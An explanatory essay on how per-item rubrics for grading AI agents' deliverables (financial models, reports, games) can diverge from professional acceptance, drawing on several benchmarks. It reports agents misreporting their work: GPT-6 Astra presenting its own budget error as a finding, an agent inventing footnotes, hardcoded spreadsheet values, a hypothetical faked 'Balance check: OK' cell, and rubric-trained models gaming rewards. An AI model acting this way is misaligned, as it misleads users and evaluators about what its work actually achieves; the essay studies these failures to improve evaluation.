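# Why per-item rubrics fall short when grading AI agents' designs, financial models and similar work

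## What is a per-item rubric, and how does it turn a deliverable into a score?

A per-item rubric is a list of separate statements about a piece of work. A grader marks each statement as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into one score. Teachers have long graded essays and projects with similar tools. In the last few years, researchers have started using them to grade the output of AI systems, especially AI agents. These are language models that work through a job in many steps, opening files, running code and calling other software.

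Agents now produce complete spreadsheets, slide decks, floor plans, animations and legal memos. The people who build and buy agents want to know whether this work meets a professional standard, meaning that a client or employer would accept it as finished. They now routinely check this with a rubric, a list of statements about the work that a grader marks one by one. Critics object that work can earn most of the marks and still be something nobody would pay for. How far the objection holds depends partly on who writes the statements and who marks them, and partly on the arithmetic that turns the marks into a score.

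### Tasks without one right answer

An agentic task has a brief, some input files, a set of tools and a deliverable, the finished file or files that the agent hands over. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the kind of request that a junior investment banker gets from a senior one. The agent finds company documents in its working folder and can query a market-data service and a database of US securities filings. It then has to produce a deliverable such as an Excel financial model with accompanying slides or a memo. Human bankers who did the same tasks needed five hours on average, and up to 21.

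Some of what agents produce is easy to grade by machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a question about a company's third-quarter revenue, which a program can grade by exact matching, comparing the answer with the right figure. Software can be graded with unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code and check that it behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of test tasks built from real problem reports on Python projects, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. Such checks are fast and cheap to run, and they give the same result every time.

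Unit tests don't work for most deliverables. A valuation model can be right in many different layouts, and two competent bankers may choose different growth assumptions that are both defensible. A test that checks for 14.2% in cell F31 will fail a good workbook that has the figure in F33, and pass a bad one where somebody typed the number in by hand. Anthropic calls such checks brittle, and the problem occurs even in programming. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical work at a command line, showed that an agent could fail because the tests required a script in a location the task had never specified. Unit tests also can't easily establish whether slides look finished or whether a colleague could follow the workbook.

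The older method is holistic judgement, in which an expert looks at the whole deliverable and gives one overall verdict, without adding up marks for its parts. For example, Lau and colleagues had bankers rate deliverables from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send as is).

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two deliverables for the same task and says which is better. A statistical method such as the Bradley-Terry model can turn many of these choices into a ranking. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared unlabelled deliverables in this way, with a human professional's work on the same task (the reference deliverable) as the standard.

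Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. With a per-item rubric, an expert writes down once, before grading starts, what the work must contain. Other people or an AI judge (a language model or agent that grades deliverables) can then do the grading.

### Items, weights and two kinds of result

An item is one statement in a rubric. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample rubric for a company buyout with ten items. The first requires the answer to give the investors' net annual return in one scenario as 29.79%, and the grader accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. The other nine check similar figures. The paper compares items to unit tests, in that each is specific, makes sense on its own and gets a pass or a fail.

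A weight is a number that expresses how much an item counts. The rubric score is the sum of the weights of the met items divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the deliverable meets the item and 0 if it does not. Lau and colleagues use this formula, multiplied by 100, as does *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports. Both then take a plain average over tasks, so a task with 150 items counts no more than a task with ten. If a rubric has no weights, every $w_i$ is 1 and the score is the share of items met. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that some rubrics also have negative weights, to penalise things a deliverable should not contain. The formula would need adjusting for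 those.

Under the stricter all-items pass, a task counts as done only if the deliverable meets every item, so the weights make no difference.

In an invented example, an agent has to build a spreadsheet model that calculates how a company's earnings per share would change if it bought another company. A senior banker writes eight rubric items and weights them on the scale that BankerToolBench uses (10 for critical, 5 for major, 3 for minor, 1 for nice to have).

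| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances in every forecast year | 10 |
| Earnings per share after the deal are right to within 1% | 10 |
| The money raised for the deal equals the money spent on it | 5 |
| Interest on the new debt reaches the income statement | 5 |
| Cost savings from the merger sit on their own adjustable line | 5 |
| A table shows how the result changes with the purchase price | 3 |
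| Input cells are in blue, as is usual in banking | 1 |
| Every sheet has a title and a date | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** |

One agent's workbook meets every item on the list except a critical one, because its balance sheet does not balance. It scores 30/40, or 75%. A second agent gets all the finance right but leaves out the three least important items, which are the price table, the blue cells and the titles. Its workbook scores 35/40, or 87.5%. Both workbooks fail the all-items pass, although the first model is broken and the second needs only a little tidying.

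The ranking of the two workbooks depends on the weights. If all eight items had the same weight, the order would reverse: the workbook that doesn't balance would get 7/8, or 87.5%, and the sound one 5/8, or 62.5%. Choosing the weights is itself an expert judgement, made before anyone has seen the deliverable. The weights also limit how much a single failure can lower the score. An unbalanced balance sheet may make every other number in the workbook suspect, but if the grader marks the other items as met, the workbook loses exactly a quarter of the score.

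An evaluator can also use an intermediate rule, such as setting a threshold for the score or requiring only the critical items. If only the critical items are required, the second workbook passes and the first does not.

An all-items pass gets harder to achieve as the rubric gets longer. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each item will pass a four-item rubric about 66% of the time and an eight-item rubric about 43% of the time. It will practically never pass a rubric with 150 items, the average in BankerToolBench. Real items are not independent, since one wrong input can spoil several at once, so the true drop is probably less steep. Still, an all-items pass rate means little without the rubric's length.

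### Where rubrics came from and why evaluators like them

A classroom rubric usually has two parts: the criteria, and for each criterion a description of what weak, middling and strong work looks like. Many educators would call a plain yes-or-no list a checklist. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, adapt three types from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately, and an atomic rubric cuts each criterion down to a minimal yes-or-no statement. The per-item rubrics in this debate are atomic. AI researchers kept the teachers' word and dropped the levels, so a deliverable cannot half meet an item unless the author splits the item in two. (The vocabulary is still loose. In some papers, LifeSearch among them, "a rubric" means a single item.)

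Rubrics were used to test language models before they were applied to agents. According to Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the early checks were simple rules about formatting or keywords. When models began to write longer texts, researchers started verifying individual facts, and later used criteria written in ordinary language. Agents produce the longest output of all, and Peng and colleagues argue that a single holistic score for it "easily hides critical errors". Critics now say much the same about averaging a long list of item marks.

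Evaluators still have good reasons to like rubrics. Anyone can audit a rubric, and a second expert can dispute it before grading starts. Peng and colleagues went through 300 items from existing benchmarks and found most of them directly verifiable. When they built their own test set, they threw out about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

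Yes-or-no marks are also fairly repeatable. Each case in that test set pairs a single item with an agent's output. Two groups of people independently marked all 2,458 cases and agreed on 90.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. However, the researchers had already removed items that depended on subjective preference, so these figures are for items that suit yes-or-no marking. Agreement would probably be lower for an item such as "the layout looks professional".

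Short statements are also easier to hand to an AI judge. Bencheck and colleagues reason that a model should, in principle, find it easier to check one self-contained claim than to assess something as vague as "usefulness". Lau and colleagues tag every item with one of six categories, among them technical correctness, internal consistency and client readiness, so a developer can see what kind of fault is lowering a score. An overall 2 out of 5 from a banker wouldn't show that. Developers also train agents on rubric marks, which give credit for partial progress that a pass-or-fail grade would not.

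### A real case: APEX-Agents

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To create the files for these tasks, teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, sending emails and producing spreadsheets and reports. For each task, an agent gets one written request, the project's files (166 on average) and applications for mail, spreadsheets, documents, code and so on, but no web search.

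Experts wrote a rubric of 1 to 10 true-or-false items for each task, with a mean of 4.06. Across all tasks, 92 have one item and 79 have two. Banking has the shortest rubrics, averaging 2.93 items, because many of its tasks end in a single number. In one task, the agent must find a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, based on the share price implied by a valuation model in the files. The agent has to work through the model and the accounts to calculate it, but the grader needs only the final figure.

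The experts included only items without which the task would be incomplete, so weights are unnecessary, and Vidgen and colleagues use the all-items pass as their main result. As a check, they had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. These experts found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the task's labels in 10% of those tasks, and the team fixed the problems.

An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, marks one rubric item at a time. It receives the request, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and the item, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Eight agents attempted every task eight times, for a total of 30,720 attempts. The judge made roughly 125,000 marks, far more than a panel of lawyers and bankers could reasonably make by hand. On the 747 marks that experts also made, the judge agreed with them 98.5% of the time. It wrongly marked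 seven items as met and four as not met. That is very accurate, but these items have definite answers, which makes them easier to judge.

In the January 2026 results, the best agent, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, passed every item in 24.0% of its attempts, but its mean rubric score was 39.5%. The difference comes from the 32.6% of attempts that earned partial credit. If attempts that ran out of steps count as zero, the partial-credit attempts met a little under half of their items on average.

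The January scores are out of date. Mercor (2026), the company behind the benchmark, has updated it to version 1.1, and its leaderboard has listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, which is not directly comparable with the January scores. The January results still show how one set of marks gave both 24.0% and 39.5%.

APEX-Agents is less informative about whole work products, because only 58 of its 480 tasks required the agent to create or edit a file. The leading agents did worse on those tasks. The other 422 ended in a typed message, and four rubric items can cover a message far more easily than a workbook or a set of drawings.

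## How often does work that meets many rubric items fall short of professional standards?

The two APEX-Agents results don't show whether a bank or a law firm would have accepted the work. For that, someone has to judge each deliverable as a whole and decide whether they would use it. Few studies publish both an item score and this kind of overall verdict on the same work. The Remote Labor Index, a test made up of paid freelance projects, has only the overall verdict. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the human professional on 15.8% of projects. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the rubric pass rate and pairwise ratings into one number, so readers can't tell from it how far the two measures differ.

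The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and has tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would not have accepted any of the work as submitted. Software benchmarks show a similar gap between the share of tests an agent passes and the share of tasks it completes, although the same tests usually determine whether a task counts as complete.

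### Why a score and a verdict can disagree

Work with a high rubric score can be rejected for three different reasons, and the earlier merger workbook example can illustrate all of them.

An averaging error occurs when a deliverable gets a high score on its parts even though one failure makes the whole unusable. For example, the grader caught the unbalanced balance sheet, but the workbook still scored 75%.

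An omission is a failure on something that no item mentions. Suppose the agent assumes that the company's sales will triple every year, but none of the eight items covers the sales forecast. If the workbook meets all eight, it scores 100%, even though the senior banker would send it back because of that assumption.

Wrong marking means the grader marks an item as met when it is not, or as unmet when it is. For example, the agent might type "Balance check: OK" into a cell of the workbook by hand, and a grader who trusts that cell will give ten points for a balance sheet that doesn't balance.

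Total scores often don't show whether work was rejected for missed items, for faults the rubric doesn't list, or despite marks that were wrong. If an employer rejects work that missed a third of its items, those items are the obvious explanation, though the work may also have unlisted faults. A rejection is clear evidence that the rubric omits something only if the work met every item and every mark was correct. Wrong marks are usually discovered only when someone grades the work again.

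### Epoch's test of its own jobs

The Epoch Automation Reports grew out of an experiment by one researcher, Anson Ho. In February 2026 he gave AI agents three pieces of work from his own job and described the results in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He had no rubric and counted a task as complete if the result was good enough that he would want to use it.

None of the results met professional standards. Claude Code rebuilt the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters, and the site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article and added the missing graphs and links after Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The article still had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied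 the main text of another article onto the publishing platform Substack but made up the footnotes.

By October Epoch had expanded this into a larger test with a rubric (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each did 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

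*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models' work on the rubric items Epoch would use to evaluate a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. But according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a human had submitted it.

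The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined, than at tasks that depended on judgement or on picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, made a cluttered graphic despite having many samples of Epoch's style. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

One failure shows how much damage a single mistake can do. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have raised the budget and rerun the experiment. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

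A rubric for such an experiment might well include items on running the pilot, recording the results, writing them up and drawing a sound conclusion. Astra's mistake would lose it the item on the conclusion, but it could still earn the others. Such a score would be an averaging error, because a reader who trusted the report would come away with a false belief about the models.

### What does 65% mean?

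Hong and colleagues warn against reading Epoch's result as "AI can do two-thirds of the job". The models may have met the easier items, and the percentage of items met doesn't measure time or difficulty. In research design, for example, models could propose promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A promising idea and a workable experiment may count equally in the score, even though the experiment is much harder to produce.

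A person who receives a deliverable that scores 65% also has to find out which parts are wrong before fixing them. Sometimes that is quicker than doing the task from the beginning, but it wasn't for Ho's article, even after forty comments.

But Epoch's graders marked about a third of the items as not met, which is enough to explain why an employer would send the work back. The result therefore doesn't show that the rubric missed anything. Reading 65% as "nearly done" would be a mistake, so this is a case of averaging error, and a fairly mild one, since 65% isn't an especially high score.

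The verdict is also closely tied to the rubric. If 100% is the level at which Epoch would automate a task, then any lower score falls short more or less by definition. A client who turned the work down without ever seeing the rubric would be making an independent judgment. To test the rubric itself, Epoch would need to check whether its staff were happy to use deliverables that scored 100%.

Chart-making was the only task on which a model came close to Epoch's standard. Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. This is good evidence that the models' failures on other tasks don't come from an impossible standard.

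However, removing the task also affects the headline, because a test that drops each task once a model has mastered it will always consist of tasks that models haven't mastered. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth, Fable had scored 100% on it, and all tasks counted equally, Fable's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and "every task" would have become "11 out of 12".

"Rejected or revised" is also a broad category. It covers both a report that an editor could fix in ten minutes and one that somebody has to rewrite. Most human drafts get revised too. Ho gave Claude two rounds of comments because he usually gets plenty on his own writing, whereas the models in October received none. A fair comparison would require knowing how often Epoch accepts an employee's first draft without changes, which is probably less than 100% of the time.

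Finally, 11 tasks is a small number. If a model could do a share $q$ of such tasks acceptably, and the 11 tasks were a random sample, it would fail all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^{11}$$

For $q$ = 24%, this comes to about 5%, which is the chance that a model able to handle nearly a quarter of this kind of work would still fail all 11 tasks. Epoch didn't choose its tasks at random, so this is only a rough guide, but completing none of the 11 is compatible with some useful ability to finish a job.

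Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the failure wasn't due to using weak models. But a model could improve from meeting 65% of the items to 85% without changing the yes-or-no verdict, which is one reason to keep the item score as well.

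### What score does failed software get?

Coding tasks allow the same comparison. Each automated test is like a rubric item, and a task counts as complete only if the agent's code passes every test.

*MLOps-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the engineering work of running machine-learning systems in real code repositories. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 68.7% of the individual tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in Claude Code passed 52.9% of the tests and completed 19.4% of the tasks. The estimates are not very precise (the interval for Codex's completion rate runs from 25.0% to 43.1%), but the gap between tests passed and tasks completed is much larger than the uncertainty.

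*GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested nine coding agents, each of which built software for 47 game-development tasks. The benchmark has two levels of checks, L1 and L2. The agents' average pass rates on L1 checks ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%, but the share of tasks on which an agent passed every required check (strict task success) ranged from only 14.9% to 55.3%.

Comparing those two ranges exaggerates the contrast, because strict success also depends on the L2 checks, which are harder. GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the highest strict success, passed 93.2% of the L2 checks on average and fully succeeded on 26 of the 47 tasks.

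With both figures, it's possible to work out how well the *failed* tasks scored. Let $m$ be the mean share of checks passed, $p$ the share of tasks on which the agent passed everything, and $f$ the mean share of checks passed on the remaining tasks. The completed tasks contribute 100% each, so

$$m = p + (1-p)f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f = \frac{m-p}{1-p}$$

For Astra, this gives (93.2 − 55.3) / (100 − 55.3), so games that failed still passed about 85% of their L2 checks.

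| Work | Agent | Checks passed | Tasks fully passed | Checks passed on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games (L2 checks) | GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 55.3% | about 85% |
| Games (L2 checks) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 51.1% | about 80% |
| Games (L2 checks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 44.7% | about 84% |
| Machine-learning engineering | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 68.7% | 31.2% | about 55% |
| Machine-learning engineering | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 52.9% | 19.4% | about 42% |

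The last column is approximate. *MLOps-Bench* pools the tests from all tasks, so the formula is exact for that benchmark only if every task has the same number of tests. For the games, the true figures are higher if an agent can miss some minor L2 checks and still achieve strict success.

Even so, the column explains an odd result in the game benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a larger share of L2 checks than Claude Opus 5 but fully succeeded on fewer tasks (21 against 24). Sol had more near misses, while the games Opus didn't finish were further from complete. On these figures, someone who needs working games would choose Opus despite its lower average check score.

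These results show no single score at which work becomes acceptable. Failed tasks averaged around 42% for one agent and 85% for another. All the work in Epoch's October test fell short, so the figure for its two leaders is their overall average, 65%. An average score of 80% could therefore mean a mixture of perfect and terrible work, or a collection of deliverables that all have something wrong with them, and a buyer would care a great deal about the difference.

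These software results are averaging errors like Epoch's. The checks caught the failures, but they almost disappeared in the mean. Unlike a rejection by an employer, though, a failed check doesn't prove that the software is useless, since a player might never notice the missing feature. Strict success requires every item to pass, and it can be too severe as well as too lenient.

Grading errors can make an all-items pass requirement even more severe. Even at the low error rate of the APEX-Agents judge (four wrong "not met" marks in 747), a perfect deliverable graded on 150 items would have about a 55% chance of failing because of at least one such mark, if the errors were independent. Automated tests can also fail correct work, as the Terminal-Bench audit showed. Some of the gap between average and strict scores may therefore come from faulty grading. The totals from *GameASG-Bench* and *MLOps-Bench*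 aren't enough to determine how much; someone would have to inspect the failed checks by hand.

### Work that passes everything and still gets rejected

There is much less evidence of omission in the strict sense, and the clearest example again comes from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in 2025 that reviewers would not accept agent-written code into a project although it had passed the project's automated tests. They objected to problems such as poor documentation, too few new tests and code that was hard to maintain. The code worked, which is what the tests checked, so neither averaging nor wrong marking can explain the rejections.

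METR's study was small and tested a model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how often this happens with current agents. It is also limited evidence about rubrics, because a test suite checks how a program behaves and isn't meant to cover everything a maintainer wants. An expert writing a rubric for the same task could easily add "the documentation covers the new feature" or "the change includes its own tests". The study shows that work can pass every check and still be rejected when the checks leave out half of what reviewers look at. It doesn't show whether experts who try to list everything still leave out something important.

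*GameASG-Bench* gives a smaller example. Astra passed every L1 check on 40 of its 47 games but fully succeeded on only 26. At least 14 games, over a third of the 40, therefore passed every L1 check but failed the full list. An evaluator who had written only the L1 checks would have called all 40 complete. The L2 checks revealed the faults, so a longer list was enough to find them without a client or professional reviewer.

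A more useful design would record separately whether the code passes the tests and whether it is good. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) comes close. It introduces SessionFarmer, which turns real developers' sessions with AI coding tools into benchmark tasks. Four models, each running in three agent programs, attempt every task three times. To count as a pass, an attempt must pass every hidden test and a separate engineering-quality gate.

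The main score, Pass@1, counts only attempts that pass both the tests and the quality gate, so a low score could come from failures on either one. The share of test-passing attempts that fail the quality gate would better show how often the tests miss quality problems. The accuracy of that measure would still depend on how well the gate matches the opinion of the people who have to maintain the code.

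## Why can a deliverable meet the listed items and still be unacceptable?

In Epoch's test and the software benchmarks, graders noticed most of the faults, but averaging made those faults look small. METR's reviewers objected to things that no test covered. Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others.

### Strengths can pay for a fatal fault

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, so high marks on some items make up for low marks on others. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, gives the example of a university student who barely addresses the task. Good presentation shouldn't make up for this, but when marks are added, it earns the same credit as it would in a relevant answer. Sadler calls addition "essentially a device of convenience", with no sound theory behind it.

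The merger workbook whose balance sheet didn't balance lost a quarter of its score, but in real rubrics the loss can be much smaller. Aich and colleagues identified the core items in 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench. They calculated that a response failing only the core item with the least weight would still score about 95% on average. That is a worst case, and partly just arithmetic, since failing one item in any rubric with 20 equally weighted items also gives 95%. More worryingly, in 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare items' weights with how essential they were, the less essential items tended to carry more weight. However, five expert personas played by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, so the human author's weights may have been right in some of those cases.

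In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained small language models to answer medical questions. An AI judge marked each answer against a list of items, and the weighted sum of the marks was the reward. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on items that physicians had written and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

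They then kept the wording of every training item, sorted the items into a few groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. A model trained this way scored 34.9 on the physicians' items, which recovers about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. So adding up the item scores caused some of the loss, although no version of the reward brought the model back to its starting score. The effect also varies by subject, and in writing tasks the same kind of additive reward improved the equivalent score. These were chat answers from small models, and an AI judge marked both measures. An agent that has never trained on a rubric also has less reason to exploit it.

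The all-items pass stops strengths from paying for faults, but long lists make it very demanding. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 items, the chance that it meets all of them is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The agent's average rubric score is 95%, and nearly two-thirds of its deliverables fail.

Misses that share a cause fall on fewer deliverables, even if the average score stays the same. In all four of these invented cases, the agent meets each item 95% of the time:

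| How the misses fall | Average rubric score | Deliverables that meet all 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 95% | 36% |
| 4% of deliverables miss everything, and the remaining misses are independent | 95% | 78% |
| 5% of deliverables miss everything, and the rest miss nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Every deliverable misses exactly one item | 95% | 0% |

Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster. BankerToolBench (Lau and colleagues) counted a deliverable as acceptable if it scored above 80%. The best agent reached that on 16% of tasks in a single run, and on 13% of tasks in all three runs. If it had had a 16% chance of success on every task in each run, it would have succeeded in all three on about 0.4% of tasks. It could evidently do certain tasks reliably and others hardly at all. This clustering across attempts doesn't establish how misses cluster within a single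 workbook, but misunderstanding a task would probably cause both kinds of clustering.

Requiring an agent to meet every item can work well when the list is short and covers the job. *iOSWorld* (2026) tests agents on 133 phone tasks with about eight items each. The share of tasks on which an agent met every item differed by about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points from its pass rate under a separate overall verdict. The average item score, 81% for the best model, was a poorer guide because agents met many items even on tasks they failed. But a financial model or a floor plan lacks the fairly definite end state of a phone task.

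Evaluators can also give a zero to any deliverable with a fatal fault. In a machining task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent programs the path of a cutting tool. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with something or gouging the part, the task scores 0, however close the finished shape is to the reference. Otherwise, the agent earns points for accuracy. The check works because everybody knows in advance that a collision is fatal.

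### The fault may lie between two parts

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a paper on presentations for bank clients, gives an invented example of a slide whose title says a company's debt fell relative to its earnings. The figures show that it rose from 2.53 to 2.99 times earnings. The slide would meet an item requiring the ratio to be 2.99 and another requiring a title that states the slide's message. It is wrong only because the title contradicts the figures, which a client would notice immediately.

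A rubric author can write an item about such a relation. Lau and colleagues describe a pitch document that gave a company's revenue over the last twelve months as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The judge marked this as a failure because a banker had written an item requiring the two figures to match.

The difficulty is that a deliverable has far more relations than parts. Sadler calls them interactions, and points out that six criteria already produce 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations. In general, $n$ items form

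$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. That is 28 for the eight-item merger rubric and 11,175 for a rubric of 150 items. Nearly all of these pairs are irrelevant, since nobody cares how the blue input cells relate to the interest on the debt. But the author has to work out in advance which ones matter.

Work with many files has the same problem on a larger scale. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 11 projects, divided into 150 subtasks, in fields such as financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety. The agents received new material and client feedback along the way and had to build on their own earlier files. An evaluator scored each subtask when the agent submitted it, then scored the final package, including whether its files agreed with one another.

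All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. In one package, the closing memo and the task register gave conflicting accounts of what was currently holding the project up. In another, the decision register still listed a dropped design decision as active. A grader looking at either register alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

The gap alone doesn't measure inconsistency, because the final package and the subtasks are graded on different items, and some of the package's items may be harder. Liu and colleagues also point out that an early error can spread through several files that all agree with one another. If an agent takes the wrong payment amount from a contract and copies it into the model, the memo and the schedule, the package will still meet every item about consistency.

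### Experts recognise standards that they haven't listed

Relations between parts are hard to list because there are so many of them. Sadler argues that some standards are also hard to list because experts become aware of them only when they look at the work. He is writing about student work with no single correct answer, such as essays, design projects and clinical consultations.

Teachers report that when they mark work criterion by criterion, they also form an overall impression, which sometimes doesn't match the marks. They may find a piece brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Many trust the overall impression and quietly adjust the separate marks until the total matches it. An outsider reading the mark sheet would think the criteria had produced the grade.

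One of Sadler's explanations for these disagreements is that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists, and that collection wasn't complete. Whichever dozen a teacher chooses, some pieces of work will have an important feature that isn't on the list.

A teacher may also discover, while marking, a criterion that they can name and that is decisive for that piece of work. If they have told the students that only the listed criteria count, they must either break that promise or give a grade they believe is wrong.

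Finally, some standards are tacit, meaning people learn them through experience and can't fully put them into words. No list can include these, however long it is, so Sadler thinks more careful wording won't remove this limit of fixed lists.

His evidence is fairly weak. It comes from conversations with academics and earlier research on judgement, and he doesn't estimate how often the disagreements occur. He also accepts that there is no independent way to find the "true" grade. When the overall impression and the list disagree, the impression could be wrong. Holistic marking has well-documented biases. For example, a teacher who likes a student's prose may overlook a weak argument.

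The argument is also somewhat weaker for AI agents than for students, because nobody has promised an agent that the criteria will stay the same. If a banker notices a new kind of fault halfway through grading, the evaluator can add an item and regrade everything, though this takes time and money. Only tacit standards remain a real barrier, and it's hard to know how many there are, because an expert who can't describe a standard also can't easily show that it exists.

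Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people discover criteria while grading AI output. Nine practitioners who use language models in real products tried a tool for setting up automatic checks. They used it to evaluate a prompt that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The tool suggested yes-or-no criteria. Participants could edit these, then gave a sample of outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their grades.

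The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading was also how they found out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after looking at more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Some participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades.

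The study was small, and its participants spent about an hour on a task they hadn't designed. A banker who has reviewed hundreds of merger models would surely start with a more stable list. But extracting names from a tweet is far simpler than building a merger model, and the participants still couldn't write down in advance what they wanted.

Some drift reflects a lowered standard rather than a discovery. The two participants who switched from "every" to "most" did so after seeing what the model usually produced, and a client would have no reason to make that concession. If a rubric's author revises it while looking at an agent's work, the agent's habits may shape the standard.

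### Signs without the substance

A rubric item has to name something a grader can check, and the easiest things to check are usually the visible signs of good work. A sound financial model has a balance sheet that balances and a table of results at different prices, but a workbook can have both and still be unsound.

Suppose an agent works out the merger in a separate program and types the results into the workbook, which contains no formulas. The balance sheet balances in every forecast year, and the earnings per share are right to within 1%. The money raised equals the money spent. The income statement includes the correct interest figure, and the cost savings have their own line, which anyone can overwrite. The price table is full of accurate numbers, the input cells are blue, and every sheet has a title and a date. The workbook meets all eight items, so it scores 40/40 and gets an all-items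 pass.

Then the client asks what would happen if the purchase price were 10% higher. The banker changes the price, but the debt, interest and earnings per share don't update. The price table may not help, since it covers only prices the agent chose and holds every other assumption fixed. If the banker types in a larger debt figure by hand, the balance sheet stops balancing. Someone will have to rebuild the model with formulas that link these figures.

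A strict grader might overwrite the cost savings, see that no other cell changes, and decide that the line isn't really adjustable. The workbook would then score 87.5%, the same as the earlier workbook that was sound but untidy.

An agent running on GPT-5.4 did this when Lau and colleagues asked it to model the software company Datadog buying a smaller one, PagerDuty, with three ways of paying for the deal. The agent did all the deal calculations in a Python script and wrote only fixed values into the spreadsheet. It had defined a function for writing formulas but never used it. The workbook scored 22 out of 100 on the bankers' rubric, which was much longer than eight items, so a rubric can expose this kind of failure.

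*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a medical experiment in which researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases, before any training, and recorded how the additive reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit the most important advice, name one more relevant item, and score well above the original.

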